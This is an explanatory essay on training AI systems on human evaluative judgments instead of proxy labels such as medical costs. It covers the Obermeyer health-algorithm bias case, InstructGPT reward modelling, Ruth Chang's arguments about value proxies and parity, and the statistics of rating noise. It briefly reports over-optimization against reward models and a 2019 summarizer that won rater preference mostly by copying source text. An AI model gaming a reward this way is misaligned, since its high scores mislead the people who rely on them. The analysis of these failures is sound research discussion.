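# Training AI on Human Evaluative Judgments Instead of Proxy Labels

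## How a training label becomes a system's objective

When an AI system is trained on human evaluative judgments, people judge what is good, bad, fair or needed, and the system learns to predict those judgments or to produce results that people will judge favorably. The usual alternative is to train on a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for what the builders care about. For example, a hospital trying to find the patients who most need help might train a system on their bills, and a video site trying to show people things worth watching might train one on clicks. Millions of bills and clicks are already stored in databases, whereas somebody has to collect considered judgments and usually pay for them.

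The target is what the builders want the system to find or bring about, and the label is whatever the training data contain in its place. The distinction matters because the training procedure uses only the label.

### The two training formulas

In supervised learning, a developer gathers $n$ past cases with known labels and adjusts a model until its predictions land close to the labels on average:

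$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the information about case $i$ (such as a patient's record), $y_i$ is its label, and $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's prediction, which depends on adjustable numbers $\theta$. The loss $L$ measures how wrong a single prediction is, often as the squared difference between prediction and label. The "arg min", $\hat\theta$, is the setting of $\theta$ that makes the average loss smallest. With squared loss and unlimited data, the best possible model predicts the average label among all cases with the same information, written $E[Y \mid X=x]$.

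This formula has no symbol for the target. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses $Y^*$ for the target and $Y$ for the observed proxy. Its examples from real systems include cost of care as a proxy for medical need, re-arrest for reoffending, and loan default for creditworthiness. A perfectly trained model returns $E[Y \mid x]$, but its builders wanted $E[Y^* \mid x]$. The gap between the two does not depend on the model, so more data of the same kind does not change it.

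Reinforcement learning has no correct answer to copy. The system produces an output, receives a number, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely:

$$\max_{\phi}\ E_{x\sim D,\ a\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,a)\,\big]$$

The situation $x$ comes from a collection $D$; for a chatbot, it is a user's prompt. The policy $\pi_\phi$ is the system's rule for choosing an output $a$ given $x$, with adjustable numbers $\phi$. The reward $r(x,a)$ is the score for that output, and $E$ denotes the average over situations and outputs. In tasks with many steps, the developer adds up rewards along the way, while a single chatbot answer needs only one score at the end. The reward sets the training objective, as the label does in supervised learning, so if $r$ counts clicks, training raises clicks.

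### What can serve as a label

Suppose a health system offers a programme of extra care but has too few nurses for everyone who might want it, so it needs a model to choose the patients. The model is meant to choose them by their need for that care, and several quite different measures could serve as a proxy for that need.

- An outcome label records what happened: what the patient's care cost the following year, or how many chronic conditions flared up.
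- A demographic proxy uses group membership, or something tied to it such as a neighbourhood, to stand for need. It usually enters as an input or a selection rule (everyone over 80 in certain districts) and only rarely as the $y$ in the formula.
- A descriptive label answers a factual question about the file. Does it list diabetes? Does it show more than two emergency visits?
- A rating records a verdict. A doctor reads the file and scores from one to seven how badly this person needs extra care, or reads two files and picks the needier patient.

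Whether a label is a rating or a description depends on the question labelers are asked, not on the format of their answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Labelers rated each output's overall quality from 1 to 7 and then filled in yes/no tags. Some tags were descriptive, such as whether the text contained sexual content, while others asked for a verdict, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Earlier in the project, labelers had also judged whether an output was "potentially harmful". The team replaced that question with narrower criteria because it required too much guesswork about how people would use the output. So a developer can have sensible reasons for drifting from the target back to a proxy.

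### The health-cost case

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for "high-risk care management", a program that provided dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score roughly 200 million people a year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors for consideration.

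The model's inputs were a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. Its training label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year, so its "risk score" predicted that spending.

The model predicted patients' costs well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995; in the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked the model only against its own label would have found few problems. Obermeyer and colleagues found the disparity when they compared the scores with medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

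At the same predicted cost, the two groups differed in how sick they were because they received different amounts of care for the same illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending per year. They had lower specialist and surgical costs but higher costs from emergency visits and dialysis. A sick person who never sees a specialist costs less and so gets a lower score. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the paper considers other explanations for the difference in care, including transport, demands from jobs and childcare, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and Black patients' lower trust in the health system.

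Obermeyer and colleagues measured the size of the gap with a simulation, without retraining a model. Wherever a White patient just above the cut-off was healthier than a Black patient just below it, they swapped the two, repeating this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. At the 97th percentile, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs*, a summary from the foundation that funded the study, describes the calculation in the same way.

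Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models on the same patients with the same method, changing only the label. They examined the top 3% of scores from each model. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label in training | Share of all costs captured | Share of avoidable costs captured | Share of active chronic conditions captured | Black patients in the top group |
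|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best in the column of its own label, as expected from the first formula. Within each of those three columns, the models differ by at most about four percentage points, and a developer could have defended any of the labels. Yet the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

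The manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It worked with the researchers to replace the cost label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

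That repair was a better outcome measure, and nobody asked doctors to rate any patient's need. People used judgment to choose the index, but each patient's label came from the records.

The study also has some unfavourable evidence on doctors' judgment. Of the patients the programme enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores, at the same enrolment rate, would have given 18.3%, a difference well within chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have given 26.9%. This is fairly weak evidence against ratings, though, because the doctors were responding to the cost-based score, administrative rules also shaped who enrolled, and nobody had asked the doctors to rate need from scratch.

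Later work supports the view that the label was the problem. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, re-examined the case using a statistic that estimates how much data a model needs to learn each group's records. When total cost defined "high risk", high-risk Black and White patients differed by 0.47 on this scale (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). When active chronic conditions defined it, the interval ran from −0.04 to 0.16, so the data showed no clear difference.

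Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, kept cost as the label and removed inputs instead. Their full model used current health, past spending and demographic variables; their smaller one used current health alone. They tested both on whether a patient had at least three chronic diseases the next year. The smaller model found more of these high-need patients at every programme size, and enrolled more Black patients too. (The public data are synthetic, generated to resemble the hospital's own.) It is odd that a model should improve when it loses information, and their algebra explains why it can. Let $X$ be the inputs that both models share and $Z$ the extra ones, and let $\hat Y_{X}$ and $\hat Y_{X,Z}$ be the best forecasts of the proxy $Y$ from each set. Then:

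$$E\big[(\hat Y_{X,Z}-Y^*)^2\big]-E\big[(\hat Y_X-Y^*)^2\big] = \Big(E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)]-E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X,Z)]\Big)-2\,E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Y_{X,Z},Y^*\mid X)\big]$$

The left side is the full model's extra error on the target. Var is variance, or spread, and the large bracket is the part of the proxy's variation that the extra inputs explain, which is never negative. Cov is covariance, the tendency of two quantities to rise and fall together. The last term is zero if the full model's forecasts do not rise and fall with need among patients with the same $X$. In that case, all the variation in the bill that the extra inputs explain becomes added error in the forecast of need. Demographic proxies carry the same danger, since group membership can predict a skewed label very well.

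### How ratings become a reward

Many tasks for language models, such as "Write a story about a wise frog", have no recorded right answer to use as a training label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a method that uses human ratings instead. People compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score well with the reward model.

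For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. Every ranking breaks down into pairs, so nine outputs give 36 comparisons. To turn pairs into scores, the team used a formula that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model, which is also where Manning's *Reward Modeling*, the published edition of Lambert's chapter, begins:

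$$P(a \succ b \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,b))}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ in situation $x$. The reward model learns the scores $r(x,a)$ and $r(x,b)$, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns their difference into that probability.

In the care programme, $a$ and $b$ would be two patients' files and $x$ the question of which patient needs extra care more. If the reward model gives the first file 1.5 and the second 0.5, the difference is 1. Since $1/(1+e^{-1})\approx 0.73$, the model predicts that a doctor picks the first patient 73% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the difference between scores.

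The reward model learns by ordinary supervised learning, with the comparisons as labels. For each pair the loss is $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,a_w)-r(x,a_l)\big)$, where $a_w$ is the option the rater preferred and $a_l$ is the other. If the doctor picks the first patient, the loss is about 0.31. If the doctor picks the second, it is about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores toward the opposite order. The finished reward model then supplies the $r$ in the reinforcement-learning formula. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, to guard against over-optimization, which is training past the point where higher scores mean better results.

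The change of objective had a large effect. Labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, and at equal size they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. But labelers also supplied the training signal, so the result shows mainly that training moved the system toward what such labelers prefer. The paper acknowledges this, describing the method as aligning the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people". Training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Labelers put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because those were what the team "really care about". Even in a project built on ratings, then, the training labels differed somewhat from the team's target, which fits Lambert's description of reward models as "proxy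 objectives".

### Stating the problem so that evidence can bear on it

Proxy-driven misalignment occurs when a system performs well on its label but badly on its target because the two differ systematically. This is distinct from model inaccuracy, which more data or a better model can fix, and from random error in the labels. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that when the label is just the target plus independent noise, extra information generally helps predict both. To tell these cases apart, Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, which asks what worries would remain if a model predicted the label perfectly. For example, a health program that selected patients using a perfect forecast of next year's medical bills would still miss sick people who get little care.

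Language models have a version of the same failure. Before people rate its outputs, a model like GPT-3 learns to predict the next word or word fragment of internet text. Ouyang and colleagues call that objective "misaligned" because it differs from the objective of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

People who favour ratings as the remedy often argue that a system can learn values only from data in which somebody has evaluated something. They are making a claim about what would happen if developers swapped one label for another, and an experiment can test it. Researchers could train two copies of the same model on the same cases and inputs, one with the best outcome label available and the other with ratings from people competent to judge the target. They could then compare the copies on a measure of the target that neither saw in training. This would show whether the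 copy trained on ratings does better, and by how much. Further tests would show whether any lead holds under heavier optimization and on cases unlike those the raters judged.

The hard part of comparing training labels is finding a measure that is independent of them. In the health-cost experiment, the model trained on chronic conditions captured the most chronic conditions, which is roughly what one would expect whether or not a count of conditions measures need well. A fairer comparison would need something like a fresh clinical examination of the patients each model selected. It would also need a fourth model, trained on doctors' ratings of need, which Obermeyer and colleagues did not build.

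## The case for training on values rather than proxies

The makers of the health-cost algorithm swapped a bad proxy for a better one. Ruth Chang, who holds the Chair of Jurisprudence at Oxford, thinks that repairs of this kind leave the basic error in place. She set out why in a talk in February 2025. As Cheng, in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, reports it, her argument runs roughly like this:

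1. People build AI systems for evaluative ends. They want the best candidate, the fair sentence or the patient in greatest need.
2. Developers train these systems on non-evaluative stand-ins, such as resemblance to existing staff. Chang calls the assumption behind this practice "values proxy".
3. No non-evaluative stand-in tracks a value across a wide range of circumstances.
4. So systems built this way will end up misaligned with their purpose in the long run, however impressive their early results.
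5. So developers should build systems that (mostly) process evaluative facts themselves, such as the fact that one candidate is more reliable than another.

### Testing the premises

The claim about evaluative ends holds best for systems that make decisions. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, contrasts these with systems that serve as aids. A career app, for example, might tell someone what share of similar people succeeded as lawyers and leave the choice to her. The app is meant to forecast correctly, so an outcome label suits it. Chang doubts that anyone could now confine AI to this role, since algorithms already choose people's news and decide who qualifies for a mortgage. An aid can also easily become a decision-maker. The health-cost score was a forecast of spending until a hospital set a threshold for it and began putting patients forward automatically.

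Developers train many decision systems on non-evaluative proxies, but this is only half true of language models such as InstructGPT, whose later training used people's ratings. Chang counts such training among the "ad hoc guardrails" that she says cannot stop developers from creating misaligned AI in the first place. She seems to dismiss it too quickly, given how much the ratings changed InstructGPT's behavior. Her better reply is that such ratings record preferences, which she distinguishes from values.

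The argument depends mostly on the claim that no proxy tracks a value across a wide range of circumstances. Cheng reports that Chang had "axiological reasons" for this claim, meaning reasons from the theory of value, but does not say what they are. The health-cost case suggests one, which is that a proxy tracks a value only while certain background assumptions hold. Spending tracks need if equally sick people receive equal care, and a count of chronic conditions tracks it if doctors diagnose everyone equally well. A developer could correct for each assumption that fails, but she would have to know which failures matter, which requires a judgment about need.

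The premise is probably too strong if it covers every possible proxy. Many philosophers hold that two cases cannot differ in value without differing in some other respect. If they are right, some formula based on non-evaluative facts would match the value in every case, though it might be too long to use. Chang needs only the weaker claim that no proxy a developer could realistically record would do so. A model trained on expert judgments still computes from non-evaluative facts, such as the words on a resume, so "processing evaluative facts" in her conclusion has to mean using evaluative labels or criteria, which doesn't require changing the inputs.

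The phrase "wide range" leaves plenty of room for good local proxies, and Chang's "mostly" seems to allow for them. Suppose one hospital uses chronic conditions to choose patients for one program, and checks the choices every year against fresh clinical examinations. The premises don't show that this will go wrong. To get from "no stand-in works everywhere" to guaranteed misalignment, Chang must also assume that the system will encounter circumstances in which its proxy fails, and that nobody will notice and replace it. That is plausible for a chatbot with users all over the world, but much less so for the hospital. The premise also depends on what "wide" means. If it means wide enough for the proxy to fail, the premise is true by definition and doesn't help a developer predict when a proxy will fail. A more definite meaning would make the premise an empirical claim about each proxy, which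 studies like that of Obermeyer and colleagues could settle.

The final step also has a gap, because the failure of proxies over a wide range is a reason to use evaluative labels only if those labels do better over the same range. Experiments can test whether they do. Evaluative facts also usually reach the computer as someone's recorded judgment, which critics say is just another proxy.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

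Chang gives the example of a hiring algorithm that looks for the best candidate by checking how closely each applicant's CV matches those of the company's current employees. It will mark down some applicants simply because they differ demographically from those employees.

Amazon built something close to this. Dastin (2018) reported on it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relying on anonymous people who knew the project. Starting in 2014, an Amazon team wrote programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, to recognize some 50,000 terms from past resumes. The models learned from patterns in ten years of resumes, most of which came from men.

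Amazon's recruiting programs gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants listed, such as the ability to write various kinds of code. They favored verbs more common on male engineers' resumes, like "executed" and "captured", and penalized resumes that contained the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to be neutral to those terms, but they could still have sorted people in other discriminatory ways. It disbanded the team behind them by the start of 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

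The story supports Chang's point that resembling past applicants is different from being good at the job. It also shows that a patch can do little while the training signal stays the same. But the models often recommended unqualified people, and according to Dastin's sources the results were close to random. The proxy was therefore poor even for Amazon's own vacancies, so the case cannot show what happens when a proxy that works well in one setting is used in a wider range of circumstances.

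Dastin also does not specify what label the models learned to predict. If the label was whether Amazon had hired the applicant, then each one recorded a recruiter's decision, and the models partly copied human judgments of merit. Someone who distrusts expert ratings could cite the same story as evidence against them.

### Small models, and preferences versus values

Amazon's 500 models were small in that each covered one kind of job in one place. Chang also thinks value-based AI must be "small AI", but she would divide it by distinct normative problem (roughly, a question about what is good or what someone ought to do). One task can contain several such problems. An employer filling a vacancy has to ask who would do the job best and what it owes to everyone who applied. Two tasks can also share a problem. For example, choosing patients for a nursing program and choosing patients for scarce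 hospital beds both depend on the patients' need.

Cheng gives little of the reasoning for this conclusion, but it probably follows from the worry about wide ranges. What counts in favor of an option changes from one problem to the next. A long illness strengthens a patient's claim to extra care but not an employee's claim to a promotion. A single model choosing "the most deserving person" in both settings would first have to determine which considerations apply, and examples from one setting would make its choices worse in the other.

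Narrowing the domain also helps proxies, because fewer background conditions can vary. So any test of judgments against outcome labels should use equally small models for both. Chang could answer that a model for one normative problem still has to work in a wide range of circumstances, since people need care in every region and income group. That seems right, but her case then depends on judgments of need being more reliable across those groups than the outcome label is.

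*How to prevent AI from taking over the world* (Chang, 2021) also gives a reason against training on people's preferences. It criticizes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that a machine should start out uncertain of its goals and learn them by watching human behavior. Chang replies that people create some of their values when they make choices. One person gives up fancy meals to use her artistic talents, while another accepts drudgery for a big house and garden. These commitments are internal, so watching what people do will not reveal exactly what they are.

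*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives everyday reasons for separating values from preferences. A preference ordering records what someone chooses but not why. A person who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others, and someone who scrolls compulsively looks like someone who values scrolling. Economists have tried to correct for this, such as by discarding choices made under addiction. But deciding which choices to discard requires a judgment about what is good for people, which preference data cannot provide.

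Developers can ask raters for a preference ("Which answer do you like more?") or for an evaluative judgment ("Which answer gives sounder advice?"). Both questions yield a pairwise comparison, and the Bradley-Terry formula treats these comparisons the same way.

### Parity

Chang's second complaint about AI design is independent of her complaint about proxies. She says developers assume that any option must be better than, worse than or equal to another. She thinks there is a fourth possibility, which she calls parity. Two options are on a par when they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Typically each is better in some respects, and overall they are in the same neighborhood of value. Chang calls choices between such options "hard choices", such as whether to become a physician or an architect. A developer could gather excellent expert judgments and still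 miss parity by fitting them to a scale that allows only better, worse or equal.

The main support for parity is the small-improvement argument. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, sets it out with Chang's example of two desserts, where all that matters is how they taste to the person choosing:

1. Apple pie tastes neither better nor worse to her than lemon sorbet.
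2. Apple pie with whipped cream tastes better than plain apple pie.
3. Apple pie with whipped cream does not taste better than lemon sorbet.
4. If the plain pie and the sorbet were equally good, then the pie with cream would have to taste better than the sorbet. It does not, so they are not equally good.

The example is about taste because the chooser can try both desserts and is the authority on what she enjoys, so it is hard to say that she is merely missing information. It is also hard to say that the desserts can't be compared, since people compare desserts all the time. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang argues against another explanation, that it is vague which dessert is better. Someone can settle a vague case by stipulation, such as ruling that anyone six feet or over counts as tall, but Chang holds that an arbitrary ruling in a hard case leaves something unresolved.

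The third step is the most open to doubt. Perhaps the pie with cream is slightly better than the sorbet, and the chooser cannot tell. Wang (2025) notes in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that a minority of philosophers think all hard choices are like this, although Wang disagrees with them. Even if they are right, the argument shows that people's considered judgments can have a pattern that "better, worse or equal" does not fit. This is a problem for anyone designing a rating scale, because the scale has to record those judgments.

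### What parity does to a rating scale

A single score per candidate can't always represent a hiring panel's preferences. Suppose a panel splits evenly between candidates A and B. Let A+ be candidate A with one more year of experience. The panel prefers A+ to A 73% of the time, yet still splits evenly between A+ and B. If an even split means equal scores, A and A+ must both score the same as B, and therefore the same as each other, which contradicts the panel's preference for A+ over A.

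Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the even split between A and B means that they have equal scores, and the 73% preference for A+ over A puts A+ one point above A. The formula then predicts that the panel will pick A+ over B 73% of the time, but the panel does so only 50% of the time. No set of scores fits all three results. If each comparison appears equally often in the data, the best-fitting scores put A+ about 0.32 above B, and B about 0.32 above A. With these scores, the model predicts that 58% of judgments will favor A+ over B and that 58% will favor B over A, although the panel split evenly on both pairs.

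A scale from one to seven has the same problem. If A and B both get a five, then A+, an improved version of A, must get either a five, which hides the improvement, or a higher score, which puts it ahead of B. Replying to Chang's 2021 essay, Stephen Downes objects that deep learning systems weigh many complex possibilities, just as people do. He is right about what goes into the calculation, but a reward model still returns one number for each option.

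Wang doubts that the obvious remedy, letting raters answer "on a par", would work at scale, because raters would have to distinguish parity from equality and from uncertainty, and few people have the concept of parity. A small group of trained raters could manage it, but they would not represent the public. A developer could avoid teaching the concept by running the small-improvement test on raters, asking them to compare A with B, and then a slightly improved A with B. This would distinguish parity from equality but not from uncertainty, since someone who is unsure about A and B may well remain unsure after a small improvement.

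### What the system should do

Chang holds that a system facing a hard choice should stop and ask for human input rather than flip a coin. On this view, outside reasons, such as saving time, might permit a coin flip, but the way the options compare never does. The person can then commit, which means putting herself behind some feature of an option and so giving herself a new reason to choose it, or drift, which means picking an option without standing behind it. A machine might predict which way she would commit, but Chang holds that the prediction cannot replace the commitment.

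Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, an interview from February 2026, raises the objection that ignoring parity matters little, since a system that does so would go wrong only in hard cases. Chang answers with the example of well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. None of the choices need be bad, but the child ends up as the person her parents wanted. This reply works well for choices about one's own life, but its implications are less clear for a care program, where the patients, nurses and taxpayers might each commit to something different. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) addresses such cases by extending parity from one chooser to many stakeholders. It argues that developers should find these choices early and bring them to the people affected, without settling the matter on their behalf.

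Chang is now trying to build systems that recognize parity. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project she leads with the roboticist Nick Hawes, using simplified "toy" models. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, supports it with a grant. In the recruitment strand, the system would flag a hard choice between candidates to the hiring committee. The members would clarify which values matter most, and their answer would shape the algorithm from then on. Another strand is an app that uses a language model to help people through hard choices in their own lives. The faculty's account gives no results, and the project does not appear to have published any.

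Neither that account nor Cheng's explains how a developer would gather evaluative data from experts, including how many to ask, what to ask them, and what to do when they disagree. For recruitment, Chang suggests that traditional rule-based systems might work well, because programmers can write evaluative criteria into them directly. Her argument against proxies therefore supports a wider range of designs than training a model on thousands of expert ratings, which is what this proposal usually brings to mind.

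### Goodman's limit and Wang's alternative

Goodman accepts parity but draws a more pessimistic conclusion. Machine learning needs an objective function that reduces success to a single number, and a single number cannot rank options that are on a par. He concludes that there is a hard limit on what AI can decide, and that more intelligence will not remove it. His main example is fairness in hiring algorithms. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, and some of the leading ones cannot in general all be satisfied at once. Goodman thinks that certain definitions are on a par and that people must therefore commit to one before a machine can apply it.

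Goodman's argument infers too much about how a model can compare options from its single-number objective function. In supervised learning, that number measures how well the model predicts its labels, and "on a par" could be one of those labels. A developer could use an ordinary loss function to train a model to sort pairs of candidates into four classes (better, worse, equal, on a par). Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) likewise defend algorithmic comparison of very different things, provided that the ranking allows parity as an outcome. Goodman's limit therefore applies to the many systems that choose by ranking options on a score, but not to all of machine learning. His fairness example does not establish parity either, because one of two conflicting definitions might still be better for a given use. These objections leave intact his claim that a machine cannot commit on a person's behalf,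 but that claim depends more on Chang's theory of commitment than on objective functions.

Wang agrees that current AI agents cannot recognize hard choices but thinks that Chang and Goodman have not shown why such agents need to. People have long let ordinary software make choices for them without requiring it to recognize parity. Stopping to ask a human is also sometimes impractical, since a self-driving car, for example, has to choose a path at every moment. Wang accepts picking at random in low-stakes choices, such as between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, though Chang would still find fault with it. Language models readily describe a choice as hard and explain why, but Wang regards this as predicting text about the choice rather than weighing the options.

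Pareto optimization does not show which choices are hard. It lists every option that cannot be improved on one criterion without a loss on another. If enjoyment is one of the criteria, preventing a genocide and eating a piece of cake can both appear on the list, even though choosing between them is easy.

Wang's own suggestion is to run several scoring models side by side, each with a different but defensible set of weights, and to treat a choice as hard when they disagree. Take candidate A, who scores 8 out of 10 for productivity and 5 for reliability, and candidate B, who scores 5 and 8. Candidate A+ is like A but scores 8.5 for productivity. The overall scores are weighted averages:

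| Weight on productivity | A | B | A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.75 |
| 0.6 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 7.1 |

A single model with equal weights gives A and B the same score, so the small improvement puts A+ ahead of B. Models with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 rank A and B differently, and they still rank A+ and B differently, though both put A+ above A. This matches the dessert example. Wang offers the scheme as a concept and has not tested it. Someone would still have to decide which weights are defensible. The scores for productivity and reliability might also come from poor proxies, so a system could handle parity well and still make the mistake described in Chang's first argument.

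### Thick models of value

Edelman, Goodman and colleagues agree with much of Chang's diagnosis. Their main example is a social media user who wants meaningful connection. The recommender system reduces this to engagement, the company reduces engagement to daily active users, and the market reduces those to quarterly revenue. Chang would change what AI systems process, while Edelman and colleagues want to change how people record values, for institutions as well as for AI.

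Proponents of "thick" models of value object to written principles as well as to preferences. Suppose a developer instructs a chatbot to "be helpful", and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The instruction doesn't settle whether the chatbot should help her pass by giving the answers or help her learn by refusing. A thick model is a representation with enough structure to define what counts as a value and how values relate to one another, without specifying which values people should hold. For example, it might not count "acquiring wealth" as a value, because people want wealth for the sake of something else.

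The most developed example they describe is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method from Klingefjord and colleagues that draws partly on Chang's philosophy. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response, and records answers such as whether the words are kind or supportive. Asking for preferences or principles would probably produce "pro-life" and "pro-choice" instead.

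This method of gathering evaluative data is described more concretely than anything in the published descriptions of Chang's project, though it collects criteria rather than ratings and does not depend on experts. When honesty and tact conflict, Edelman and colleagues would look for a more comprehensive value, such as respect for the other person, that explains when each should take priority, whereas Chang would say that sometimes no such value exists and someone has to commit.

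The researchers proposing thick models describe them as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations. They also warn elsewhere that in long conversations with an AI system, it becomes hard to tell what a person would have said unprompted from what the model suggested and the person accepted. An interview with a language model is this kind of conversation, so some of the values it records may have come from the model.

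## The objection that a rating is itself a proxy

Interview answers, expert scores and pairwise comparisons all enter the training data as records of what somebody answered. If a doctor reads a patient's file and rates the patient's need 6 out of 7, the 6 records what the doctor did, just as a bill records what the hospital charged. Critics conclude that training on ratings replaces one proxy with another. Guerdan and colleagues classify labels this way, and their examples of proxies include supervisors' performance reviews, which stand in for job performance, and people's annotations of which online comments are "toxic".

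If ratings replace $Y$ in the first training formula, the gap between label and target remains, which supports the critics. The critics can also use Chang's premise about stand-ins against her conclusion, because the fact that a doctor entered a 6 is as non-evaluative as the amount on a bill.

Ratings may even be harder to audit than bills. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that cost was a poor proxy for medical need by comparing it with medical records. For someone who suspects that doctors misjudge need, the obvious comparison is another doctor's rating.

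### Value, shared bias and individual noise

The ways in which a rating can go wrong fit into a short equation:

$$r_{ij} = v_i + b_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the rating that rater $j$ gives to option $i$, and $v_i$ is the option's true value. The shared bias $b_i$ is the error that every rater makes about option $i$. The individual noise $e_{ij}$ is the error specific to one rater on one option, such as a tired doctor's misreading of a lab result. This noise averages zero and is independent across raters.

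A bias that all raters share does harm only when it affects some options more than others. The ranking stays the same if every doctor scores every patient one point too high, but patients who describe their pain calmly drop down the list if every doctor underrates them. A well-known example in language models is the preference for longer answers. Zhu, de Souza and colleagues (2024) note in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* that raters tend to prefer longer answers even when these are less informative, and that models trained on such preferences write longer answers.

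The equation assumes that each option has a single true value, whatever anyone thinks of it. Someone who accepts parity will doubt this for hard choices, but can still use the equation for easier cases, where one patient clearly needs more care than another.

### Choosing the best of 100

Suppose 100 patients are candidates for one place in a program. Their true need follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. One doctor rates each patient. The ratings have no shared bias, but each has individual noise that also follows a bell curve with variance 1. The program takes the patient with the highest rating.

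The variances of need and noise add, so ratings have variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest rating averages $2.51 \times 1.41 \approx 3.55$. Need and noise contribute equally to the spread of ratings, so on average they contribute equally to the highest rating. The chosen patient's true need therefore averages 1.77, compared with 2.51 if ratings were perfect.

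The overstatement comes from picking the patient with the highest rating, which favors patients whose ratings happened to be too high, even though the doctor is not biased about any particular patient. A hospital that looked only at the ratings would think the patient it picked was twice as needy as they really were.

More raters can help. If four doctors rate each patient independently and the program averages their scores, the noise variance falls from 1 to 1/4, and the chosen patient's need rises to about 2.24. But if the four doctors all make the same error about each patient, their average contains exactly that error, and the figure stays at 1.77. In general, with $k$ raters, shared bias of variance $s^2$ and individual noise of variance $n^2$, all following independent bell curves:

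$$E[\text{true value of the chosen option}] \approx \frac{2.51}{\sqrt{1+s^2+n^2/k}}$$

If half of the error variance is shared and half is individual, one doctor gives 1.77, four give 1.97, and an unlimited number would give only 2.05. High agreement between the doctors shows that $n^2$ is small but not how large $s^2$ is, because doctors who share all their errors agree perfectly.

### A warning from 2019

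OpenAI researchers encountered shared bias in one of the first projects to train language models on human comparisons, three years before InstructGPT. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues hired labelers to compare summaries of Reddit posts and news articles, then trained GPT-2 on about 60,000 of their judgments for each task. In the final evaluation, labelers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news.

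But the model was mostly copying. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. A program that just copied the first three sentences of each text beat the human-written summaries even more often, in 97% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 89% for news.

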